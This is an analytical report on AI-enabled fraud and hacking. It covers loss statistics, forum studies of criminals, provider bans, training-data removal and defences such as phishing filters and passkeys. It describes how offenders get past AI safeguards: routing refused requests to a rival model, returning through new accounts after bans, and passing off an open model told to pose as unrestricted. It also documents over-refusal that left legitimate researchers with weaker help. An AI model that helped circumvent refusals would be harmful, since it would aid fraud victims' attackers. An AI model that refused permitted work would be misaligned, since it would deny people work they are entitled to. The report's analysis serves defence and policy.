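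Chainalysis grouped scams by whether they had sent cryptocurrency to Chinese-language sellers of AI tools, many of them on Telegram, rather than by whether they used AI. Burns Koven acknowledged that many scammers buy AI by ordinary means, which this data does not capture, so the comparison group probably includes many AI users. If AI does raise revenue, the measured gap would therefore be smaller than the true effect. The sellers offered face-swapping and deepfake software as well as language models, so the gap is weak evidence about assistants in particular.

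The more serious problem is that successful operations have more money to spend on tools. A scam that already takes in thousands of dollars a day can afford face-swapping software and has enough staff to use it, while a beginner with three victims may buy nothing. This alone could produce a large gap in revenue between scams that buy AI tools and those that don't, even if the software were useless. Larger operations also make more payments of every kind, which gives Chainalysis more chances to find one that went to an AI seller.

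The testimony gives good reason to suspect this explanation. In what appears to be a similar comparison, scams that used phishing kits were 688 times "more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. Buying a phishing kit is very unlikely to multiply a scammer's income by 688. Big, professional operations buy kits and accounts, and they probably buy AI for the same reason.

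The daily figures also suggest that scams linked to AI sellers earned more by collecting more payments, not larger ones. Dividing daily revenue by the number of payments gives about $138 per payment for these scams and $133 for the others, though this is a rough calculation because it divides a median by an average. AI could have helped the scammers reach more people, but having more staff would explain the difference equally well.

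Following the same operations over time would be more informative. If a scam operation's revenue rose soon after it first paid an AI seller, and the revenue of similar operations that bought nothing did not, the evidence that AI helped would be much stronger. Even then, the operation might have bought AI just as it was expanding for other reasons, such as having recruited another hundred workers.

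## How much real crime involves AI

Official crime statistics have only just begun to track AI. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from people and businesses. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first in the series to count complaints that refer to AI. Of the 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, 22,364 (2.2%) referred to AI. The losses reported in these complaints came to $893 million, or 4.3% of the $20.9 billion total.

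| Type of crime | Losses in complaints that mention AI | All reported losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $632.0 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Business email fraud | $30.3 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $19.5 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar scams | $19.0 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Fake jobs | $12.6 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
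| Impersonating officials | $7.1 million | $798 million | 0.9% |

In business email fraud, criminals break into or imitate a company's email to redirect a payment. The table leaves out some types of crime. Even the full list accounts for only $799 million of the AI losses, and the FBI doesn't explain the rest.

The average loss was about $40,000 in complaints that mention AI and $20,000 in the others, but much of that gap comes from the types of scam involved. Investment scams are unusually costly, and they made up 71% of the AI losses but only 41% of all losses. Among investment scams alone, the averages were much closer, at about $145,000 with a mention of AI and $117,000 without.

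Some of the smaller figures are hard to interpret. Each complaint gets only one crime type, so a romance-baiting scam that ends in a fake investment may count as an investment scam. The $19 million for romance scams therefore probably leaves out much of the money lost to romance-baiting. The FBI also reports losses of over $5 million from calls that imitate a relative in distress, but it does not say whether all of them used a cloned voice. The business email figure comes from only 135 complaints, and one more fraud the size of the Arup transfer, which cost about $25.6 million, would have nearly doubled the total losses.

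The figures contain almost no information about intrusions. Only 16 ransomware complaints mentioned AI, and none reported a loss. The FBI leaves lost business and repair costs out of its ransomware figures, and some victims give no amount.

### Why the count could be too low or too high

A complaint counts as AI-related if it refers to AI, even if nobody has established that the criminal used it. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, describes the $893 million as losses "tied to AI-related scams", which is a stronger claim than this definition supports.

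The count is probably far lower than the number of scams that use AI, because victims see only the finished message and can't tell whether the scammer used an assistant to translate it or suggest a reply. The FBI says criminal groups in Southeast Asia run most of the cryptocurrency investment scams that cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025. If the daily ChatGPT use that insiders described to Gressel and colleagues is typical of these groups, AI played some part in losses several times larger than $893 million.

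In the FBI's figures, investment complaints that mention AI account for $632 million of more than $8 billion in losses. The FBI similarly concludes from this gap that many victims don't realise AI was involved, but its reasoning is weak because the same gap would appear if most investment scams used no AI. Only evidence from the scammers' side, such as the interviews, can show which explanation is right.

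The count could also be too high. Some victims may blame AI because they have read about deepfakes, or because being fooled by advanced technology is less embarrassing. In Heiding and colleagues' large experiment with recorded scam calls, participants mistook most of the human callers for AI. A complaint about a fake fund that promised profits from AI trading software would also fit the definition, even if the scammers used no AI.

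Some complaints may not be about AI-assisted scams. Complaints that mention AI account for 38% of reported losses from copyright infringement and counterfeiting, by far the highest share of any crime type. Some of the people who filed them may have been complaining that an AI product copied their work.

Even when a crime did involve AI, the AI may not have made a difference. A scammer who used ChatGPT to correct the grammar of a message might have got the same money with the mistakes left in.

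### How $893 million becomes $6.3 billion

Many victims never complain to anyone. Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026), in an update published in July, tries to correct for this and estimates the true cost of AI-related crime at $6.3 billion. It starts from a 2017 survey by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, in which about 14% of fraud victims said they had reported the crime to the authorities. If 14% of losses also reach the FBI, the total is

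$893 million ÷ 0.14 ≈ $893 million × 7.1 ≈ $6.3 billion

The survey measured the share of victims who report the crime, but the calculation should use the share of lost money that is reported. The Consumer Federation of America acknowledges that the two shares could differ, because people may be more likely to report large losses. The difference can be large. Suppose 90 people lose $500 each and 10 people lose $50,000 each. If 10% of the first group and half of the second report the crime, the authorities hear from 14 of the 100 victims. But those 14 lost $254,500 of the $545,000 total, so the right multiplier is about 2.1. Multiplying the FBI's figure by 2.1 would give $1.9 billion.

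The estimate could also be too low because the survey asked about reports to any law enforcement body, and IC3 is only one of the places where a victim can report a crime. The share that reaches IC3 could therefore be lower than 14%.

The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of survey. Among the other estimates the Consumer Federation of America lists, a 2025 Pew Research Center poll found that 26% of people who lost money to an online scam or attack contacted law enforcement. Research by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, found that only 2.6% of victims complained to a government agency. The same method would give $3.4 billion with the first rate and $34 billion with the second.

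These multipliers don't correct errors in the count of AI cases. Using them means assuming that victims who don't report would have mentioned AI as often as those who do, and every wrong guess about whether AI was involved carries over into the estimate. The $6.3 billion is therefore a rough estimate of losses in cases where the victim would have mentioned AI, not of the losses that AI caused.

### Losses were already rising

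The FBI has no AI figures for earlier years, so nobody can yet say how fast that category is growing. Total reported losses go back much further:

| Year | Reported losses | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

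The two years in which losses grew fastest by percentage came almost entirely before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the two largest dollar increases came in 2024 and 2025. People could cite the percentages to dismiss AI's role or the dollar figures to blame it, but neither measure shows what losses would have been without AI.

If all the losses in the AI category had been new in 2025, they would account for about a fifth of that year's $4.3 billion increase. AI's real contribution could still have been larger, because the category leaves out uses of AI that victims can't see.

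Losses also didn't grow fastest in the type of crime where AI came up most. According to the Consumer Federation of America, losses to people impersonating officials rose by 97% in 2025, although under 1% of those losses came from complaints that mention AI. Losses to investment scams, where AI came up most, rose by only 32%. This is only weak evidence against AI as the main cause of the growth, because victims may recognise AI more easily in some scams than in others.

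Other changes could explain much of the increase. More than half of the losses reported in 2025 involved cryptocurrency, which lets victims send large sums abroad quickly. The Consumer Federation of America cites FTC figures showing that losses to scams on social media have grown eightfold since 2020. AI may have helped these scammers too, but so did the platforms' ability to show advertisements to likely victims.

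Complaint numbers can also jump for reasons largely unrelated to crime. The FBI recorded 2,856 complaints of phishing and similar deception from people aged 60 and over in 2023, and 48,064 in 2025. Changes in how people report complaints or how officials record them probably explain part of this 17-fold rise. Only 803 of the 191,561 complaints about phishing and similar deception from people of all ages in 2025 mentioned AI.

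However, Javelin, an American research company that surveys consumers about fraud, found in its 2026 study that scam losses had fallen. Surveys include people who never complain to the FBI, so their results can move in the opposite direction from the FBI's figures. The fall doesn't prove that AI had no effect, because banks may have blocked more payments while scammers became more persuasive.

Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* summarises a study with the Alan Turing Institute, which found that criminals' use of AI was at an early stage but accelerating substantially, particularly in areas such as financial crime. This is a judgement about the trend and includes no total to compare with the FBI's.

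### What criminals tell each other

Researchers can see the criminals' own perspective on criminal forums. Members ask for help, advertise services and complain about products, usually without knowing that researchers are reading.

The largest study of AI on these forums is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026). The researchers searched an archive of more than 100 million posts for AI-related terms and kept 97,895 discussions that began between November 2022 and December 2025. They selected about 3,200 of these for close reading, some at random and some with the help of software, and one researcher read more than 20,000 others.

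They found that many people asked for free access to criminal chatbots such as WormGPT, but hardly anyone described using one to produce something that worked. Experienced programmers said that ordinary assistants saved them time, mostly on routine code and often in their legitimate jobs. Beginners benefited less because they didn't know what to ask for or how to spot mistakes.

Hughes and colleagues argue that programming skill was never the main obstacle for most of these people. A beginner can already buy or download an attack program, so an assistant that writes a mediocre new one adds little. It is harder to run the business, which includes finding customers, avoiding bans and getting paid.

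AI was more useful in schemes that already depended on automation and earned very little from each attempt. Forum members used it to fill websites with text that earns advertising money, run social media bots and chat with people under a false identity. Some of these schemes made only a few hundred dollars a week.

AI also took business away from some of these people. Members who ran website schemes complained that Google's AI summaries were reducing their traffic. Some romance scammers believed that potential victims were turning to chatbots for company, or had become suspicious of anyone who might be a chatbot. One member advised another, who was working with a real woman, to advertise that she was real and charge more.

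The study found that AI had not transformed the technical side of crime or turned beginners into capable hackers. AI had made inroads into spam, bots and some romance scams, however, so the headline of the University of Edinburgh's announcement, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, goes too far.

Forums also give only a partial view, because Hughes and colleagues studied ones that anyone can join and would miss organised groups that talk in private. For example, they found little about voice cloning in frauds against companies, though prosecutors and victims have described such cases. They argue that if AI had brought large gains, members would be selling tools and guides based on it. That argument is reasonable for specialised hacking tools but weaker for scams, because a scammer who uses ChatGPT to translate has no special product to sell and little reason to discuss it.

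*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) reached a similar result for fraud on Dread, a dark-web forum. It sorted discussions by stage of crime and found more than 1,000 that involved AI. Of these, 86% concerned early stages such as learning techniques and building tools, and only eight concerned carrying out the fraud or extracting the money. AI did not appear in discussions of those last two stages until 18 and 27 months after ChatGPT's release.

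This fits the evidence that people still handle the most valuable part of a scam. But it may also reflect what criminals are willing to write down, since asking how to build a tool is safer than describing a recent crime. In the stage where AI was discussed most, posts about it drew no more response than other posts, which suggests that members now treat it as routine.

### Whether 2026 changed the picture

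Hughes and colleagues later extended their study to cover discussions up to 10 July 2026. From January, large numbers of forum members began using Claude for programming, at about the same time as legitimate companies did. They still used it mainly for the ordinary code that any online business needs. Beginners kept complaining that they couldn't get useful results, and members often announced a finished AI-assisted project and then lamented that it made no money. The researchers read only 575 discussions closely for this update, so it is less thorough than the original study.

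Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports growing demand for AI specialists, with more offers to hire or work with them since January 2026. Criminals evidently think the skill is worth paying for, but the offers also suggest that many lack it themselves. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* describes a forum study, co-authored by the criminologist Benoît Dupont, that found sellers promoting AI systems that make fraudulent calls and talk to the victims, though the advertisements don't prove that the systems work. The study also found services that soon disappeared and buyers who disputed their quality.

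In October 2025, OpenAI reported that the offenders it had banned were mostly adding AI to their existing methods to work faster, and that its models had not given them new kinds of attack. OpenAI can see only its own users and has an interest in a reassuring answer, but the forum researchers, who don't sell AI models, reached a similar conclusion.

For scams, this still describes most of the 2026 cases, including the network in Poipet, though the Chinese dating apps went further.

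In Anthropic's September 2026 cases, some attackers left long stretches of an intrusion to AI agents. Breaking in with stolen passwords is an old method, but an agent that tries thousands of them overnight lets one person reach more victims. Whether a method is new is therefore a poor guide to how much harm AI adds.

The forum studies and Anthropic's cases are compatible, because the forum studies mostly cover unskilled offenders, while Anthropic's cases involve notable attackers. If AI mainly helps people who are already capable, a small group could cause much more damage while the average forum member notices little change.

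### What would separate AI's effect from other causes

Two numbers would be needed to work out how much money AI has added to criminals' takings. One is s, the share of losses that come from scams using AI. The other is m, the amount those scams take divided by what they would have taken without it. If L is total losses, the part that AI caused is

s × L × (1 − 1/m)

Suppose AI lets scams take 25% more money, so that m = 1.25. If the FBI's 4.3% were the right share of losses from scams that used AI, AI would have added about $180 million to reported losses in 2025. If the share were half, AI would have added about $2.1 billion. Nobody has a good estimate of either m or the share.

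Investigators could examine the phones and computers seized in a random sample of fraud cases to estimate how many of the scammers used an AI assistant, and what they used it for. This would reveal translation and drafting that victims can't see, and exclude complaints in which the victim only guessed that AI was involved. The sample would still over-represent criminals whom the police manage to catch.

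Estimating m requires a comparison. When a provider bans a scam network, the network loses its assistant on a known date, and payments to its cryptocurrency accounts may be visible on public ledgers. Researchers could compare its income before and after the ban with that of similar networks over the same period:

effect of the ban = (change in banned networks' income) − (change in other networks' income)

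Subtracting the second change removes causes that affect everyone, such as a rise in the price of Bitcoin. The result would probably understate AI's effect, because a banned network can switch to another model within hours. A long outage at a major provider would allow a similar test that isn't limited to networks investigators had noticed.

Translation is one of the uses of AI that scam workers describe most often, so AI should help scammers most when they target countries whose languages few of them speak. If scam losses since 2022 have grown faster in those countries than in English-speaking countries with similar banking rules, that would be evidence that AI has had an effect. Older translation software had already lowered the language barrier, which would make the difference harder to detect.

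All of these comparisons would be easier with an annual fraud survey with the same questions each time, including whether victims reported the fraud and how much they lost. The most recent national survey the Consumer Federation of America could use for its multiplier is from 2017, five years before ChatGPT.

Dupont suggested a cheaper early warning to Help Net Security: tracking the share of malicious products on criminal markets that claim to use AI. A sudden rise would be worth investigating, but sellers also label products "AI" to make them sound modern, so the claims would need testing before anyone treated them as evidence of AI use.

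## What reduces the harm

Safeguards in an AI assistant can only stop crimes that depend on that assistant. A bank that holds a suspicious payment can also stop a fraudster who wrote every message without AI. Safeguards are still worth having if criminals who lose access to one assistant have to use something worse, and people disagree about how often that happens.

### Whether refusals only send criminals elsewhere

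The case against refusals is that criminals can choose among many models, including open-weight ones that no provider can switch off, so a refusal delays them by a few minutes. Meanwhile, some honest users lose help they need because the assistant misjudges them.

Defenders of refusals reply that switching has costs. The next model may be weaker, setting it up takes time, and each attempt on a monitored service gives the provider another chance to notice. Suppose a share g of attackers give up after a refusal, and the rest achieve a fraction r of what they would have achieved with the original assistant. The refusal then reduces harm by

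1 − (1 − g) × r

If 10% of attackers give up and the rest switch to a substitute that is 80% as useful, harm falls by 28%. If the substitute is just as good, harm falls by only 10%.

For scams, r is probably close to 1, because many models can write or translate a friendly message. For intrusions, it is lower. In joint British and American tests published by NIST, the US standards agency, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in the simulated network attack, while the leading American models reached 28.5. An attacker who switched to Kimi K3 would have met less resistance, but the model would have been much less capable at hacking.

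Some criminals unknowingly pay for AI tools that are weaker than models they could download for free. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) describes a study by the Russian security company Positive Technologies and a centre at ITMO University of leaked code from a criminal "hacking AI" service. The service ran on an open Mistral model instructed to pose as an AI without restrictions, and it mostly retold public articles about security. It was advertised as able to scan networks and generate self-changing viruses, but it could do neither. About 200 of its more than 4,000 registered users had paid.

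Leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, which gives a rough idea of how long restrictions delay attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a 2026 paper on the release of open-weight models, cautions that such figures don't measure how long a particular attacker needs to obtain a substitute, or what an attack then costs. The paper also counts the time defenders need to find a substitute they can legally use. If criminals find one faster than hospitals do, withholding a model could hurt defenders more than attackers. The delay ends permanently once a capable model is public. The UK AI Security Institute calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

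### What offenders did after refusals and bans

Offenders often use several models, and OpenAI reported in February 2026 that they may use different ones at different points in their work. This doesn't prove that they switched because a model refused. In the dating-app fraud that Anthropic uncovered, the operators used each company's model for a different task, and Claude had refused almost none of the requests it received.

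Anthropic's clearest example of displacement is a service for biologists that routed requests to a rival's model if Claude would refuse them. The developer tested the routing with requests that Claude normally refuses, and the test failed if any reached Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

Refusals sent one group to a competitor, but they left a researcher working on bird flu with a weaker assistant. Anthropic's filters blocked the work on its stronger models, so the researcher spent weeks using two of its weakest. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design.

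Banned users can return through new accounts. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba's copying of Claude, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. In October 2025, OpenAI described a returning group that produced propaganda. None of the documented returns involved cybercrime, but scammers and hackers can open new accounts just as easily, so they probably return too. Neither company reports how often they do.

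Anthropic's best evidence for its safeguards is that the cyber-attackers it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 all used its weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and it found none using its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic says the safeguards on the stronger models greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber tasks. According to Guru and colleagues, the company's most capable models have filters that block prohibited requests, such as developing ransomware, as they arrive.

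Other explanations are possible. Anthropic did not offer Mythos to the general public, so few criminals could have tried it. Some misuse may also have gone unnoticed. Attackers may not have needed a stronger model, since Opus and Anthropic's smaller models were enough to break into an airline and a technology provider. The finding suggests that strict safeguards can stop criminals from using a model, but in these cases criminals did serious damage with the same company's less protected models.

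Monitoring, unlike refusals alone, also lets a provider warn others about attacks. Anthropic could warn victims, authorities and other AI companies because the attackers had used its service, and it passed details of the dating apps to Apple and Google. An attacker who moves to a private model escapes this monitoring. A provider that turns suspicious users away at the first odd request may therefore learn less about them than one that watches for a pattern and then bans the whole group, though waiting gives the group more time to do harm.

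Hughes and colleagues draw on earlier research into "whack-a-mole" enforcement, in which each closed service soon reappears elsewhere. They argue that this enforcement adds enough difficulty and expense to stop many criminal schemes from growing, even though it looks futile. The same could be true of bans on AI accounts. A network that must replace its accounts every few weeks can still operate, but it has to pay for new ones and rebuild its software around them.

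### Leaving hacking out of the training data

Refusals are especially weak in open-weight models, because users can undo the training that produces them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that users can delete code meant to block harmful uses, or train the model further for a harmful purpose. A developer can try to avoid this problem by never teaching the model the dangerous skill.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had risen steadily as training continued. Moonshot traced the increase to security-related text in a middle stage of training and to security exercises in a later stage, where the model learned by trial and error. For the public release, it removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

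Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal, using an in-house test built on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, the core of many operating systems. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model had chosen. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for two other open-weight models.

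| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but it reversed only about a sixth of the unfiltered version's 57-point gain over Kimi K3. The released model still solves about four-fifths of the tasks. Moonshot ran the test itself, though a company trying to look cautious would probably have reported a larger effect.

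Removing security material from the training data probably had a small effect because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one. A developer could remove more, but at some point the model would get worse at programming and fewer people would want it. Attackers can also restore some of the missing knowledge by training the model on security material themselves. Moonshot's comparison doesn't show how much that would cost.

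Here too, an attacker could switch to another model by downloading DeepSeek's open-weight model, which Moonshot itself reported did slightly better on the test than the trimmed Kimi. Moonshot says it only wanted to keep its open release from extending what AI can do in hacking, and that closed models released at least three months earlier are still ahead. It also considers open models useful to defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

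Removing training data offers almost no protection against scams. A developer can leave out exploit code, but scam messages use the same language as friendly letters and business emails, and a model trained without those would be of little use to anyone.

### Access for verified defenders

Security professionals need many of the abilities that criminals want. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and a tester's request can look identical to an attacker's. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that AI agents could bring such testing to organisations that can't currently afford it. If an assistant refuses the work, those organisations' flaws remain unfixed, and a criminal using another model may find them.

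Providers have responded by checking who is asking. Anthropic blocks requests for plainly prohibited work. For riskier requests that could help attackers or defenders, its Cyber Verification Program lets approved defenders continue. This is a form of structured access, an idea the governance researcher Toby Shevlane has championed. Under structured access, the developer keeps a dangerous capability behind an interface where it can monitor, log and restrict use.

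Providers have to keep watching users after approving them, because a verified identity doesn't prove good intentions and approved access can be stolen. One criminal linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies they had broken into and extorted. One of the students in the Chinese-speaking espionage operation had been an intern at a security company. Both could have shown a provider real experience in the field. Anthropic also reports that criminals have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes, so each newly approved organisation gives criminals another place to steal access from.

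Verification also favours established firms over small charities with one technician and volunteers who maintain free software, and it lets a private company decide who counts as a defender. Open-weight models avoid that problem by giving everyone the same access, including attackers.

In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI had requests refused while taking part in authorised research, which hints at how often assistants refuse honest security work. Over-cautious refusals would also hurt ordinary people who want advice about a suspicious message. OpenAI says people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. That ratio relies on the company's own count of scams, which leaves out any it failed to recognise, and one scam can do far more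 harm than one check prevents. Still, an assistant that refused to discuss fraud at all would leave many potential victims without help.

### Catching phishing emails

Email filters can block a malicious email whichever AI model the attacker used, but only if they recognise the message. Czybik and colleagues report that in the Braunschweig test, the university's commercial spam filter and a second security system flagged only one of 3,949 emails (0.03%). The emails read like ordinary correspondence, whether a person or an AI had written them. The filters had one disadvantage in this test, because the links were harmless and a filter that looks for known malicious pages had nothing to find. Czybik and colleagues add that filters could have caught the campaign once somebody noticed that it reused the same sender names.

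Language models can identify an email's purpose, which older filters do poorly. Heiding and colleagues asked two models from 2024 to rate how suspicious 381 emails were and counted any score above 50% as an alarm.

| Emails | Number | Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised an alarm | GPT-4o raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written, for the study's volunteers | 51 | 100% | 15% |
| AI-written, for invented people | 250 | 100% | 18% |
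| Ordinary phishing | 53 | 81% | 69% |
| Written by human experts | 9 | 100% | 55% |
| Legitimate | 18 | 0% | 11% |

How well AI models detect phishing depends heavily on the model and on the question it is asked. Claude caught 97.25% of the phishing emails, and all ten that it missed were ordinary ones. GPT-4o caught only about a quarter, even though it wrongly flagged two of the 18 legitimate emails. The models did better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked what its sender wanted, although asking about suspicion made Mistral's model flag many legitimate emails.

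Claude's perfect record on legitimate emails is weak evidence, because 18 is a tiny sample. Its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 15%. This is important because most email is honest. If b is the share of emails that are phishing, d the share of phishing that the filter catches and f its false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are correct is

b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a company receives 100,000 emails, of which 100 are phishing. A filter with Claude's detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would catch 97 of them but also flag 999 legitimate emails, so only 9% of its alarms would be correct. At a 15% false-alarm rate, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct, and staff would soon ignore it.

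Most of the AI-written emails in the test also came from the researchers' own system, so they may have shared features that made them easier to spot. Claude's stated reason for suspicion was often the sender's address, and that clue would be missing if a criminal wrote from a colleague's hijacked account.

Heiding and colleagues estimate that screening costs $3 to $9 per thousand emails, and that most models would already prevent more losses than they cost to run. But the defender has to screen honest emails too. If one email in a thousand is phishing, screening costs $3 to $9 per attack, about 100 to 300 times the 3 cents that Czybik and colleagues spent to write a phishing email. A company can easily afford this if a single break-in would cost it a million dollars, and prices have probably fallen since 2024.

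### Training staff

Many employers train staff to recognise phishing, often by sending them fake phishing emails. The evidence on whether this works is mixed. Czybik and colleagues cite three studies that found training effective and three that found it had limited impact. Heiding and colleagues doubt that training will offer enough protection against AI-written attacks, and list common problems such as low engagement, irrelevant content and infrequent sessions.

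Even very good training would not stop everyone from clicking. If it halved the click rate on the tailored emails in Braunschweig, from 10.4% to 5.2%, the chance that at least one person in an office of 20 clicks would fall only from 89% to 66%.

Two of Braunschweig's own training exercises in 2024 had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%, while the similar password notice in the later trial had a rate of 4.1%. The drop is encouraging and training may have helped, but Czybik and colleagues say holidays and unused accounts may also explain it. Training on old examples could also leave people unprepared for an email about their own research, which more than twice as many people clicked on.

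### Making a stolen password less useful

In a large organisation someone will nearly always click a phishing link, so what the attacker can do next matters. Czybik and colleagues consider technical limits the most reliable protection, though their trial did not test any. They recommend requiring more than a password for important services, giving each account only the access its owner needs, and dividing networks so that an intruder cannot move freely.

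Some login methods resist phishing much better than others. A code sent by text message helps if the attacker has only the password, but rented phishing services can already capture the code. A security key, a small device that the user plugs in or taps, checks the website's address before it responds. On a fake page the address is wrong, so the attacker gets nothing useful, however convincing the email was. Passkeys, which store a similar key on a phone or computer, work the same way.

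Attackers can avoid the login. The Russian group in Anthropic's report mainly tricked people into approving its access through a genuine sign-in process. A criminal linked to ShinyHunters took more than 2,100 sets of tokens, the digital passes that keep people logged in. A stronger login does not help once a thief has a valid pass, so organisations also need passes that expire quickly and accounts with limited access. Intruders used one software provider's systems to reach data from roughly 200 of its customers. Separating those customers' data more strictly might have limited the theft to a few of them.

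### Calling back, delaying payments and sharing losses

An employee can check an unusual payment request by ringing the supposed sender on a number already on file. This works against a perfect voice clone as well as a clumsy email, because the scammer does not control the real person's phone. It fails if the employee rings a contact supplied in the message, such as the fake lawyer in the alleged fraud against a New York investment bank. It also takes a few minutes per payment, which is trivial for a $2 million transfer but tiresome for every $50 invoice.

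Call-backs don't protect people from an invented lover or financial adviser, because there is no real person to call. Strong logins don't help either, because the victim logs in and sends the money willingly. The payment system is often the last chance to intervene. Delaying a payment gives the victim time to talk to a relative and the bank time to notice that the receiving account was opened recently.

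Rules that make banks refund part of what scam victims lose give banks a financial reason to check suspicious payments. Suppose one in 50 payments flagged by a bank's software is a fraud of £10,000. If the bank bears half the loss, checking each flagged payment saves it £100 on average (£10,000 × ½ × 1/50). If the victim bears the whole loss, the bank saves almost nothing by checking. Making the receiving bank share the loss would also give it a reason to close accounts that launderers use.

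The other 49 customers in that example have a legitimate payment delayed, and some will be buying a house. People might also take less care if they expected a refund, though a victim of romance-baiting is unlikely to be weighing the risk. And rules for banks don't cover the many payments that victims make in cryptocurrency. A bank can still stop the transfer that buys the cryptocurrency, but only before the money leaves.

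### What each protection covers and who pays

| Protection | Most useful against | Little use against | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and monitoring | Intrusions that need a leading model | Scams that any model can write | AI providers and honest users they refuse |
| Removing training data | Intrusions with open-weight models | Phishing and romance-baiting | Developers and defenders who use the model |
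| Email filters | Phishing | Phone calls and private chats | Employers and email services |
| Security keys and passkeys | Stolen passwords | Payments the victim makes willingly | Online services and their users |
| Limits on each account | Intruders who already have one account | Scams on individuals | Employers |
| Call-backs | Impersonation of a known person | Invented lovers and advisers | Staff who make the calls |
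| Payment delays and liability | Fraud by bank transfer | Theft of data | Banks and their customers |

Safeguards in assistants help most against intrusions, where an attacker with a weaker model may be unable to finish the attack. For scams, a mediocre model is often good enough, so protections around logins and payments help more.

An employer that buys security keys protects its own money, so it has a reason to pay for them. An AI provider that refuses criminals mostly protects people who are not its customers, and it loses some business when it refuses honest requests. Competition therefore pushes providers to do less than would be best for everyone. Someone at home privately texting a stranger is the least likely to have any of these protections, because no employer filters the messages or requires a second signature. Nobody else will see the payment before it goes through unless the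 bank has a reason to ask questions.
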